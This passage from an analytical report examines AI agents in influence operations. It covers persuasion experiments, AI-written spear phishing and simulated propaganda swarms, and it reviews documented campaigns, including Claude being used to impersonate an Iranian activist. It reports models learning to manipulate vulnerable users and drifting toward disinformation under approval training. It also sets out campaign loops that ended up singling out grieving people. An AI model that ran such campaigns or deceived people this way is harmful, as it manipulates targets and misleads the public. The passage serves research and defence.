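Almost all of these results come from people paid to sit through a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, had registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could raise the topic without arousing suspicion. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

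Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while a single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. A broader measure that combined three questions showed an effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to discuss basic income. Four in ten people in its group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. When the topic came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More frequent exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier chats had offered the most chances to raise the topic received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they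 were no more persuaded.

The chatbot did not overcome this even though it started out knowing something about many of its users. The researchers had asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual model. They did not vary this knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Users noticed the persuasion. They rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

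An influence operation's agent can raise the harbour expansion in its first message, but it has to get a stranger to answer and keep talking, and real campaigns have mostly struggled to get any engagement. Suppose the harbour campaign writes to 5,000 residents, 100 of them (2%) hold a full conversation, and the agent wins over 21 of them, gaining 21 votes. If tailoring raised agreement by 0.43 points, it would add less than half a vote, even if every point of agreement were a vote. Getting 3% of residents to talk instead of 2% would add about ten votes. A profile may therefore be more useful for finding people who will reply than for deciding what to tell them.

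The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations on political issues. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI raised charitable donations out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. This decay doesn't matter to an operator who wants a vote on a particular day or a payment during the conversation, but one who wants a lasting change of opinion would have to keep returning to the same people. These experiments didn't measure whether that works.

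### A few selected people

All these averages could hide large effects on a few people, which is a serious objection to drawing conclusions from them. An operator may not care about ordinary voters and may want only a few people, chosen because they are in debt, lonely or angry. An average gain of 0.4 points from tailoring could mean that everyone moves by 0.4 points, or that one person in fifty moves by 20 points and the rest don't move. The difference would hardly matter to the harbour campaign, but the second case would be far more valuable to the operator who used Claude to look for informants among Uyghur fighters in Syria, provided that the system could identify the one in fifty.

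Some evidence supports the objection. People differ in how far AI moves them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. In the 2026 study, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Tailoring may also matter more on some issues than on others. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Tappin and others in which almost any message shifted opinion on basic income, but only targeted messages clearly shifted opinion on an immigration policy.

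Most of this evidence shows that an operator can gain by choosing recipients well, not that the chosen people respond unusually strongly to messages written for them. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also contains some evidence against the idea that a few groups are highly susceptible. It divided participants by demographic, political and psychological traits into 49 overlapping groups. AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of them, and the lead ranged only from 3.3 to 9.0 points. But these were broad categories of people who had volunteered for online surveys, and the researchers warn that people who would not sign up for such conversations may react differently. Someone who is isolated or desperate for money could belong to any of the 49 groups without affecting its average much.

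Romance fraud is closer to the approach that worries people. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer builds an emotional relationship over time and then exploits it for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people exchanged messages with an AI agent and with human operators for seven days. They trusted the AI agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the humans. This suggests that an agent can maintain a relationship with one person well enough to get them to do what it asks. The experiment doesn't show how much a profile of the person helps, because it compared an AI agent with human operators.

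*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports an experiment with older people, a group often considered vulnerable. The 108 volunteers, all in California, received fraudulent emails written by AI models, and some clicked. Because the emails came from a small set of templates, the experiment can't show whether personal details would have made them more effective. It also had no younger volunteers for comparison, so it can't show whether age makes people more susceptible.

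None of these experiments selected people for a particular weakness and then had the same model write to them with and without their profiles. An ethics board would probably not allow such an experiment on people in debt or grief. The idea that tailoring works especially well on vulnerable people is plausible, and operators have acted as though it were true, but it is untested. The experiments that did isolate tailoring gave their models much less information than years of someone's posts would provide, which may understate the benefit of tailoring. They may also overstate it, because participants supplied accurate information about themselves, whereas an operator relies on guesses that are often wrong.

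### Fraudulent emails

Research on fraud offers more evidence on personal details, though the outcome is different. In spear phishing, someone sends a deceptive email aimed at a particular person, usually to make them open a link or give something away. A person who clicks has mistaken the message for a genuine one but has not changed their beliefs.

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people, randomly divided into four groups of about 25. They recruited the participants mainly through universities, and all had agreed to receive targeted marketing.

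| Who wrote the email | How far it was tailored | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, for comparison | Slightly, to a university audience | 12% |
| Human experts | One email to suit the whole group | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI, with a person able to correct it | A separate email for each person | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues emphasise that automated emails did as well as those of human experts. The table also shows that a single well-judged email, which experts wrote for 25 students and researchers, had the same click rate as AI emails tailored to each recipient. This was despite recipients citing personalisation more often as a reason for trusting the AI emails (about 40% of those who explained their reaction, compared with about 20% for the experts' email). The experts' email would presumably have done worse with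 a more varied audience. Because the emails differed in both writer and tailoring, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tailoring.

A newer experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of personal details. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 American workers using four levels of information. The lowest level contained only the workplace. The next added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the highest a colleague and a shared project. The workers knew the emails were fake and rated examples from every level. Each step up made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest.

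The extra details also meant that, among people who said they would not click, more chose to delete the email and fewer chose to report it, which would leave an organisation with less warning of an attack.

Personal details helped when they matched the person's job and routine, but wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The workers had supplied the information themselves, so messages based on inferred traits would probably arouse suspicion more often. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 35 AI-written emails, with readers less suspicious of those that seemed more personalised (a correlation of −0.49). Neither result shows how people would act in a real inbox. On that question, Francia and colleagues defer to a field experiment by Czybik and others, who delivered AI-written emails to about 7,700 people.

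Personal details may matter more in fraud than in political argument. Knowing the ferry worker's circumstances helps a model choose which point to make about the harbour, while a correct detail in a fraudulent email makes the sender seem to be someone with a right to know it. An influence operation that poses as a neighbour or colleague also needs that credibility, so the phishing results may be a better guide to its first message than the political experiments.

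### What a person added to the automated emails

In Heiding and colleagues' last group, human reviewers could correct the profile or the text before an email went out. They corrected the profile in 8% of cases, mainly to make sure that the system had researched the right person, and changed the text in 48%. Three-quarters of the text changes affected only one or a few words. The researchers judged that 71% of the emails across both AI groups needed no changes. In a comparable 2023 experiment, three-quarters of the AI-written emails had needed changes to be credible, relevant or both.

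The click rates for the reviewed and the automated emails differed by 2 points, which is half a person in a group of 25. With groups this small, a real difference of 25 points in either direction could have gone undetected, so the experiment does not show how much a reviewer adds to the success of such a campaign. The edits are better evidence than the clicks, and they suggest that by late 2024 there was little left for a reviewer to improve in the emails.

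Checking an email that needed no changes took about a minute, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes. For the 58,500 people on the loose-threshold list in the earlier example, a one-minute check of every message would take one employee 975 hours, or about half a year of work. Writing them all by hand would take the same employee nearly 17 years. A sponsor could easily afford the check, but Heiding and colleagues conclude that the improvement in quality it brings is already hardly worth the cost.

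Their reviewers checked for wrong recipients and wrong wording to make the deception work better. It was not their job to ask whether someone should receive the email at all. Recipients never had any protection from such a reviewer, so a sponsor who removes one gives up only some quality control.

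## How agents run a campaign and revise it from feedback

Heiding and colleagues sent each of their fraudulent emails once. A campaign that runs for weeks can also be adjusted in response to replies. Revising the plan after results is the last of the seven decisions. Software that makes this decision also changes most of the others, because the revised plan determines whom to contact next, what to write and which account to use.

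Most designs use a loop. A person gives a goal to a coordinating model, which writes guidance for a group of agents, each with its own persona. The agents post, send messages and answer replies. Software measures the results, for example by counting replies or shares, and returns the figures to the coordinating model, which revises its guidance. In the first week of the harbour campaign, residents might answer messages about noise twice as often as messages about house prices. The coordinating model would then instruct the personas to write about noise. Nobody in the sponsoring government would need to read a message or know that the plan had changed.

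People can also revise a campaign from feedback, but slowly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the Internet Research Agency to illustrate the limits of human operators. In 2016, 70% of the agency's Twitter content reached only 1% of users, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI agents with enough data may run millions of tiny A/B tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed. In each test, an agent would try two versions of a message on similar groups and keep the one that does better.

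That forecast depends on a very large supply of recipients. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 2% reply rate from a 3% one takes about 3,800 messages for each of the two versions, so a million such tests would need 7.6 billion messages. This limits public posts less than private messages, because thousands of people may see a single post.

### Swarms and levels of capability

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

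1. keeps persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and human responses;
4. operates with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across platforms.

The third property is the feedback loop, and the fourth is as ambiguous as other claims of minimal oversight.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks to African countries, treats the properties of a swarm as matters of degree and places AI-enabled operations on a four-level scale. The last column of the table applies these levels to the choice of recipients.

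| Level | What the AI does | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | People |
| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Runs accounts with different identities that post aligned content | Mostly people |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement by changing messages or targets, and coordinates the accounts | Agents, with less supervision |
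| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and redistributes tasks | Agents, which can also change what they are looking for |

Machines start choosing recipients at level 3. At level 4, an agent trying to defeat the harbour expansion might stop persuading the expansion's supporters and try to keep them at home on polling day instead. Accounts that repost the same material on a fixed schedule are not a swarm, however many there are, and neither are several accounts that one person runs with a chatbot's help.

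The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale and treats level 4 as speculative. It expects mixed operations first, with local people contributing judgement, cultural knowledge and credible accounts while AI provides volume and translation. Most of the detailed evidence on adaptive campaigns therefore comes from simulations.

### Campaigns on simulated platforms

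*IO Factory* is the largest of these simulations and has three kinds of actor. Civilians are simulated users who make up the audience. Operators are agents that pose as ordinary users. A manager, which never posts, receives summaries of the campaign's progress and sends the operators private guidance. Each operator sees only part of the platform. It uses one call to a language model to choose its next action from a permitted set and another to write any text the action needs. A controller checks the action against the rules before it takes effect.

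A campaign has ten phases. The operators first study the population (reconnaissance), prepare arguments (narrative design) and set up their accounts (infrastructure). They then publish the first material (content production), relay it through other accounts (laundering), bring it into wider conversations (integration) and repeat it widely (amplification). During absorption, they step back while civilians encounter the material. During adaptation, the manager compares the results with the goal and can revise its guidance, return to an earlier phase or move on to the final evaluation.

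Olejnik explains in *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* that the researchers specified what to influence, in which direction and within what limits. The models then chose every individual action. "Fully autonomous" is a fair description of those actions, but the researchers also fixed the phases and the permitted actions, so the system probably belongs on level 3 of the ladder.

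In the main experiments, 1,000 operators targeted 10,000 civilians. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians but no manager or operators. One campaign tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, while the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. After subtracting the change in the baseline, the campaigns moved the average civilian's views in the intended direction by 0.130 points on Russia, 0.132 on insects and 0.336 on institutions, on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the system can run at that scale.

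These numbers say nothing about how far real people would move. The paper itself warns that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". A civilian's opinion is a number, which a formula updates when the civilian encounters a relevant post:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model supplies the formula's values for persuasiveness, direction and confidence, and the simulation's settings and records supply the other inputs. A post that the model rates as persuasive changes opinions because the formula dictates it, and 1,000 operators pushing in one direction were almost bound to move the average. Differences between the campaigns are just as artificial. In the campaign against public institutions, 90% of the encounters that the software processed changed a civilian's score, compared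 with 29% in the insect campaign and 34% in the Russia campaign.

The experiments also can't show what the feedback loop adds, because their baseline had no operators. Testing that would require comparing operators who adapt with operators who stick to the original plan.

A smaller study at the University of Southern California comes closer. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated 50 agents on a platform modelled on X. Ten were operators who promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of each:

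| What the operators had | Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | Comments by ordinary users per operator post |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The goal and the names of their teammates | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| The goal, the names and a joint review every five rounds | 1.19 | 0.33 |

In the reviews, operators saw figures on their recent posts and then proposed changes, which a coordinating model condensed into five strategies. The reviews brought a modest gain in re-shares but did not increase comments or make the audience more varied. Operators in all three conditions also had feedback on their own posts, so the table shows only what the joint review added. With three runs per condition, some of the gain could be due to chance. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later got consistent results with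 500 agents.

To separate the effect of using more accounts from the effect of posting more, Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, showed simulated users the same number of campaign posts from either one account or four. In 112 matched comparisons, four accounts did not reliably change opinions more than one. The estimate slightly favoured four accounts among the smaller models and one account among the larger models, but both differences could be due to chance. Real campaigns may still gain from having many accounts, because they can reach more people, approach different groups or exploit people's sense of belonging, which the experiment did not test.

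Reach and persuasion also do not always increase together. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues at the University of Murcia tested three strategies on networks of 1,000 agents in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (2026). They varied the share of hostile accounts from 0% to 45% and ran each setting five times.

- Hostile accounts that introduced a new narrative reached more than 80% of users only once they made up 30% of the network.
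- Accounts that amplified an existing narrative usually reached more than 80% even when they made up only 4%, but they added little to the change in beliefs that happened without them.
- Accounts that replied to a narrative with counter-messages reached almost everyone and changed beliefs the most.

Each strategy had a different topic, which may explain part of the difference. The simulation had no moderation or recommendation algorithm, and the researchers measured beliefs by asking a language model what each simulated user would think after reading the posts.

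Buitrago López and colleagues describe their campaigns as hybrid rather than fully autonomous because people set the goals and chose the strategy. But for amplification and counter-messaging, the agents watched the discussion and then identified the narrative to support or attack, so the person who launched the campaign knew its topic but not what it would argue.

### A targeting decision that nobody made

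A loop can choose recipients in the same way. Suppose the harbour campaign's agent is told to get as many replies as possible. It sorts residents into three groups by what they post about and writes to some people in each. Those who post about local politics answer 2% of the messages, and those who post about fishing answer 3%. Those who have recently lost a relative answer 6%, perhaps because they are lonely or glad that someone has written.

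The agent then follows a common rule for learning by trial and error. It sends 90% of its messages to the group with the best reply rate so far and divides the other 10% equally among all three groups, in case the rates change. Of the next 10,000 messages, the bereaved get 9,000 plus 333, or about 93% of the total. The agent can expect 577 replies, compared with 367 if it had divided all the messages equally among the groups.

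In general, if the agent spreads a share *e* of its messages evenly across *k* groups and sends the rest to the best one, the best group receives:

(1 − *e*) + *e* ÷ *k*

The formula doesn't include the size of the group's lead. If the bereaved answered 3.1% of messages instead of 6%, the agent would still send them 93% of its messages once it had enough data to rank them first.

No one decided to target grieving people. The software may not have a label for them, since it could have formed groups from patterns in the posts and given each group a number. In the terms used for the seven decisions, a human was in the loop for setting the goal but out of the loop for selecting individuals.

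An official approved the goal before anyone knew the reply rates and before bereaved people were chosen as targets. Under the same instruction, 93% of the messages would have gone to people who post about fishing if those people had replied most often. The official approved a rule for choosing targets without the information needed to predict who would be targeted. A weekly report that replies were up by more than half wouldn't show this either.

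An official who tells a machine to maximise replies can reasonably be held responsible for the result, because the official could have foreseen that some vulnerable people would be more likely to answer a stranger. But being responsible for a result does not mean having decided on it. An official who would have removed the bereaved from a list of proposed groups had no opportunity to do so.

An experiment produced a similar result, although the model was not told to target anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to get good ratings from simulated users, who told it about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rated it more highly when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The others preferred sound advice. Even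 when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it treated everyone else appropriately. At that rate, someone who checked 50 random conversations would have had a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

The researchers had written hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, which probably made these users easier to recognise than real people. The model also learned only how to treat the people who came to it, not whom to contact. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained to maximise ratings can single out a small group that nobody specified. Williams and colleagues found that further safety training and filtering by model judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

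### Where the loop breaks down

A feedback loop improves whatever it measures, which may not be what the sponsor wants. Some of the 577 replies in the harbour example will be requests to stop writing, but a simple count of replies would include them as successes. In the Murcia simulation, a loop that measured reach would have favoured amplification, even though amplification barely changed beliefs. In the California study, users who already shared the campaign's politics adopted its hashtag soonest, so a campaign that measures hashtag use may focus most of its effort on its own supporters.

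Measuring opinions directly is harder than counting replies, because software has to infer the author's opinion from a text. In an exploratory test by Usman and Williamson, two model judges agreed on only 43.6% of their labels for the simulated users' positions. They also disagreed about which way the tested measures had moved opinion. A keyword search missed close paraphrases of a false claim, and a semantic similarity score confused support for the claim with rebuttals of it. A coordinating model that relied on such measurements might drop the arguments that were working.

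Training agents on audience approval can also make their messages less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had pairs of messages compete for the approval of a simulated audience and trained two small models on the winners. In an election task, the share of messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for a Qwen model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for a Llama model, even though both were instructed to stay truthful. In a social media task, Qwen's share rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. A sponsor who rewards popular messages could therefore make a campaign somewhat less honest without meaning to.

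Personas can also change, particularly when someone argues with them. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models write 11,520 replies to posts on a Reddit debating forum, using eight personas and 180 topics. None of the replies was a refusal. When far-left and far-right personas answered the original post, 42% to 64% of their replies were extreme, depending on the model. When they answered a counterargument, 69% to 85% were. A sponsor who approved a persona after reading its first replies would have underestimated how extreme it becomes in an argument. If extreme replies also provoke more answers, a campaign revised according to the number of answers will reinforce the change.

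Each of these exchanges ended after one reply, so the study doesn't show how a persona changes over weeks. A language model was the only judge of the replies, and one of the four models it judged was a version of itself. Olejnik did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

Platforms can interrupt this feedback loop by finding the accounts, and coordination makes them easier to detect. In the California study, the operators' posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. The operators also re-shared the same posts far more often than ordinary users. Both signs grew stronger as the operators coordinated more closely, so the changes that made the campaign more effective also made it easier to detect. But these operators had no instructions to hide. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate the patterns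 of genuine grassroots movements, and describe detection as a continuing arms race.

Conversations may also reveal that an account is run by an AI agent. Olejnik suggests looking for unusually regular reply times, posting hours that match across accounts, and a voice that becomes more uniform as an exchange goes on. His study did not compare the personas with human accounts, some of which also repeat the same opinions in the same tone for years. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that models perform worse in many African languages, which makes invented personas in those languages easier to recognise but also makes the software that looks for them less effective.

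When a platform removes an account, it cuts off the relationships that the account's persona has built. If the platform instead reduces the account's visibility without saying so, the campaign continues with misleading data. Replies fall because fewer people see the messages, but the coordinating model may attribute the drop to what the messages say.

Other machines can also distort the data. In the California study, when operators knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of fellow operators' posts. This rose to 96% when they also knew who their teammates were. One operator's stated reason for re-sharing a post was that several teammates had already engaged with it. A coordinating model that counts such re-shares is partly measuring the campaign's own activity. Agents also influence one another's language. Usman and Williamson found that simulated users began to use slightly more similar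 words when they saw the posts other agents had liked most, though this did not mean their opinions converged.

A campaign can exclude its own accounts from the count, but it can't easily identify other people's bots. Suppose the harbour agent tries a fourth group in which no person replies, but 7% of the accounts are bots that answer every message. This group has the highest reply rate, ahead of the bereaved at 6%. Under the same rule, it receives 92.5% of the messages, and about 96% of the campaign's replies come from bots.

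## What people and machines decided in known operations

Outsiders have to work out from partial evidence which decisions in a real operation were left to software, whereas researchers who simulate a campaign already know. An AI company can read what an operator asks its model to do, but Anthropic writes that it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation goes live. A social media platform sees the accounts and their posts, but often can't tell whether a person or a program decided to publish them. Neither is likely to see how the sponsor chose the goal.

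Anthropic's misuse report covers nine influence operations. People set the goal in all of them, and in most they also supplied the topics and talking points. The operations differ in how many of the later decisions people made themselves.

### The cloned activist

The best-documented use of an agent to approach individuals is GTG-84006, an operation that cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group also known as the MEK. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his writing style, then told it in Persian that it was now the activist. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts it talked to did not realise that an AI was involved.

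The operators' choice of whom to impersonate also determined whom these conversations could reach. The operators did not need to rank strangers by how likely they were to answer, because the activist's contacts already had a reason to reply to him.

The operation also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group. It built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals from about 52,000 archived messages. Anthropic does not report whether Claude or an operator decided which of these individuals to contact. That decision could matter a great deal, because a recipient in Iran with an arrest record may be in danger if the authorities learn of their contact with an exiled opposition group.

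People reviewed at least part of the operation's work. Anthropic found that a committee ran an approval process and that "content correctors" passed material to managers in a formal review. It also found that the shared agent's long-term memory files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. This is compatible with human review, because an agent can draft articles and Instagram posts overnight for a committee to approve in the morning.

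The operation had one of the most formal review processes in this report, but Anthropic's account leaves it unclear whether anyone reviewed the messages that reached individuals. A committee is unlikely to have approved every line of a live chat, though a single operator might have read Claude's replies before sending them.

### Automatic campaigns that left little to the machine

GTG-54006, a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, delegated much less than its description as running "with minimal human oversight" suggests. According to Anthropic, one person in Gaibandha District ran it through 29 Claude accounts. A script prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image-generator prompts. The known output of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories equals 100 such batches. The operator turned the material into videos, and a second script queued them on YouTube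 weeks or months ahead.

Claude chose the words, and probably invented many details of the accusations against rival politicians. The operator had already chosen the party to support, the audience of rural voters with limited literacy, and a "hot and aggressive" tone. The campaign did not select individuals. It also had little scope to learn from results, because its videos were queued a month in advance. On the four-level scale that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose, the operation would be at level 1, AI-assisted content production, even though it ran almost unattended.

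Two other commercial or political operations worked similarly. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous public comment on electricity prices and the opposition. The operator had decided the core messages beforehand and used the same template to advertise retail brands. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The articles were tailored to national and political segments rather than individuals, apparently to suit paying customers.

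The Malaysian election platform gave its users more direct control. They could use a dashboard to set how many artificial views each politician's account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million in support of the prime minister. A person entered that number, and the platform had roughly 1,000 fake accounts to generate the activity. The same dashboards reported likes and views from those accounts, with totals in the millions for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, which counted the platform's own activity and so did not measure public support.

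The model decided more in an earlier case, the commercial "influence-as-a-service" network that Anthropic described in its first threat report, in 2025. Claude decided when accounts would comment, like or share. These decisions about timing and accounts can also affect who is approached. If a persona likes or answers a post by the ferry worker, the ferry worker gets a notification, so the software has in effect chosen to contact them.

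### Files on lawmakers and UN investigators

The operation GTG-84002 selected individuals mainly to inform officials about them. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its one operator used Claude through a persona called "Deadshot". Over hundreds of sessions, a doctrine file repeated that the mission was a coordinated effort to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" (the Brotherhood is an Islamist movement).

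With Claude's help, the operator compiled detailed files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Other files covered United Nations investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. The operation also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss group.

The doctrine file listed senior Emirati officials as the intended readers of some of this material. If an official read the 18 files and chose three lawmakers to lobby, a person would have made that decision, but Claude would have helped determine which facts the official saw. Anthropic does not explain who picked the 18 lawmakers. An operator might have typed in their names or asked Claude which lawmakers mattered most on Sudan, and the files could look the same either way.

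The operation also used real people to deliver its messages. Claude wrote testimony for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the Emirates. Anthropic says in its overview that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of this case it says it cannot confirm that the testimonies reached their intended audiences. If the speakers did read out the texts, they had the last chance to review and change them, though the sponsor may have hidden from them who was behind the words.

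### Agents that ran their own accounts

The strongest claims about delegation come from a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Tan and Volz, published on 18 September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, the investigation traced campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The groups built their agents from open-weight Chinese models and let the agents open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok.

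US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. IsraelInfo's *Китай, Иран и Израиль строят автономные армии ботов для сетевой пропаганды*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, calls these first attempts still crude.

The officials' examples of stages involve producing and coordinating content. They do not include setting the goal or picking particular people to approach, so "every stage" does not necessarily mean that the agents made all seven decisions. The reporting is good evidence that agents can open accounts, write posts and keep a network's messages consistent, but weak evidence that they chose whom to target.

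IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, is based in Tel Aviv and was founded by former employees of the spyware company NSO Group. The investigation found that it had used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts that discussed Israel's coming elections, with posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without much success.

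Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign. Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026) quotes the company as calling the work "defensive research", and Sellek says the purpose was to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posts on both sides of the Netanyahu question would fit a test, but also an attempt to stir up argument or work for more than one client. Whatever the goal, by the company's own account people bought the identities and then let agents decide how to use them. If the agents were commenting on real users' posts, even a defensive test would have exposed people to machine-written political comments before an election.

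### Meta's more cautious account

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the Times investigation, was more cautious. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, found some form of generative AI in every influence network it described. But it had "not yet seen" hostile groups use agents extensively at scale, and it wrote that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevented full automation.

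Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran that posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The case resembles the Iranian network in the Times investigation, which Walla reports also posed as Americans. But Meta describes "operators" who produced and spread content, "some" of it AI-generated, and does not mention agents that ran the network by themselves.

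If the two accounts describe the same network, we still can't tell who made the decisions from Meta's use of the word "operators". Meta uses it throughout its report for whoever is behind a network, including an Israeli network whose comments were largely automated. A platform has limited means of telling whether a person or an agent took an action, particularly when the traffic comes through rented servers, as it did here. American intelligence agencies may have had evidence from the operators' own systems that Meta lacked.

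The reports may also describe different networks. The 35 accounts Meta reported would be a small part of the thousands that the Times attributes to all the campaigns together, and Meta's report mostly covers the first half of 2026. The Israeli network in Meta's report does not obviously match IntelEye's either. It had a similar number of accounts, 1,259 on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta's list of its targets includes France, Britain and several African countries, and not Israel.

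Part of the apparent conflict comes from a shortened quotation. The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta as saying that AI is now part of systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention". The full phrase in Meta's report is "minimal human intervention per unit of output", which is a much weaker claim. If five people spend an eight-hour day managing software that posts 20,000 comments, their combined time comes to 7.2 seconds per comment. That is minimal intervention per comment, even if they spent the whole day choosing targets and changing the plan. Meta also says only that its findings "suggest" this, after describing groups that were experimenting with automation.

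The Israeli network, for example, connected an AI service to clusters of fake accounts and used it to write thousands of comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. Most of these comments were replies to the network's own posts, meant to make those posts look popular and get them shown to more people. The network's operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

In the Iranian network, by contrast, the operators approached individuals themselves. They tagged journalists and politicians in posts, and directly messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose working together, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said none of these attempts succeeded. As in the American army manual, the individuals they approached had followings of their own.

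The Times and Meta reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because hundreds of agents opening accounts can be unprecedented and still fall short of extensive use at scale. Neither report provides good evidence that an agent selected a person, won their trust and changed the plan according to their replies.

### Who made each decision

The table compares the three most detailed Anthropic cases with IntelEye's accounts. "Unclear" means the published reports do not give a definite answer.

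| Decision | Cloned activist | Emirati campaign | Bangladeshi fake news | IntelEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People | People | One person | People |
| Population searched | People, by choosing whom to impersonate | Probably people, through the doctrine file | One person | Probably people |
| Individuals selected | Unclear | Unclear; Claude helped write the files | No individuals selected | Unclear |
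| Message | Claude, with a committee approval process | Claude, following the doctrine file | Claude | Agents |
| Timing and account | People chose the activist's identity; software coordinated Instagram posts | Unclear | One person set the schedule | Agents, using accounts that people bought |
| Live reply | Claude; any human review is unclear | None reported | None reported | Agents commented on posts; no conversations reported |
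| Revision after results | People updated the agent's instructions | Unclear | None reported | Unclear |

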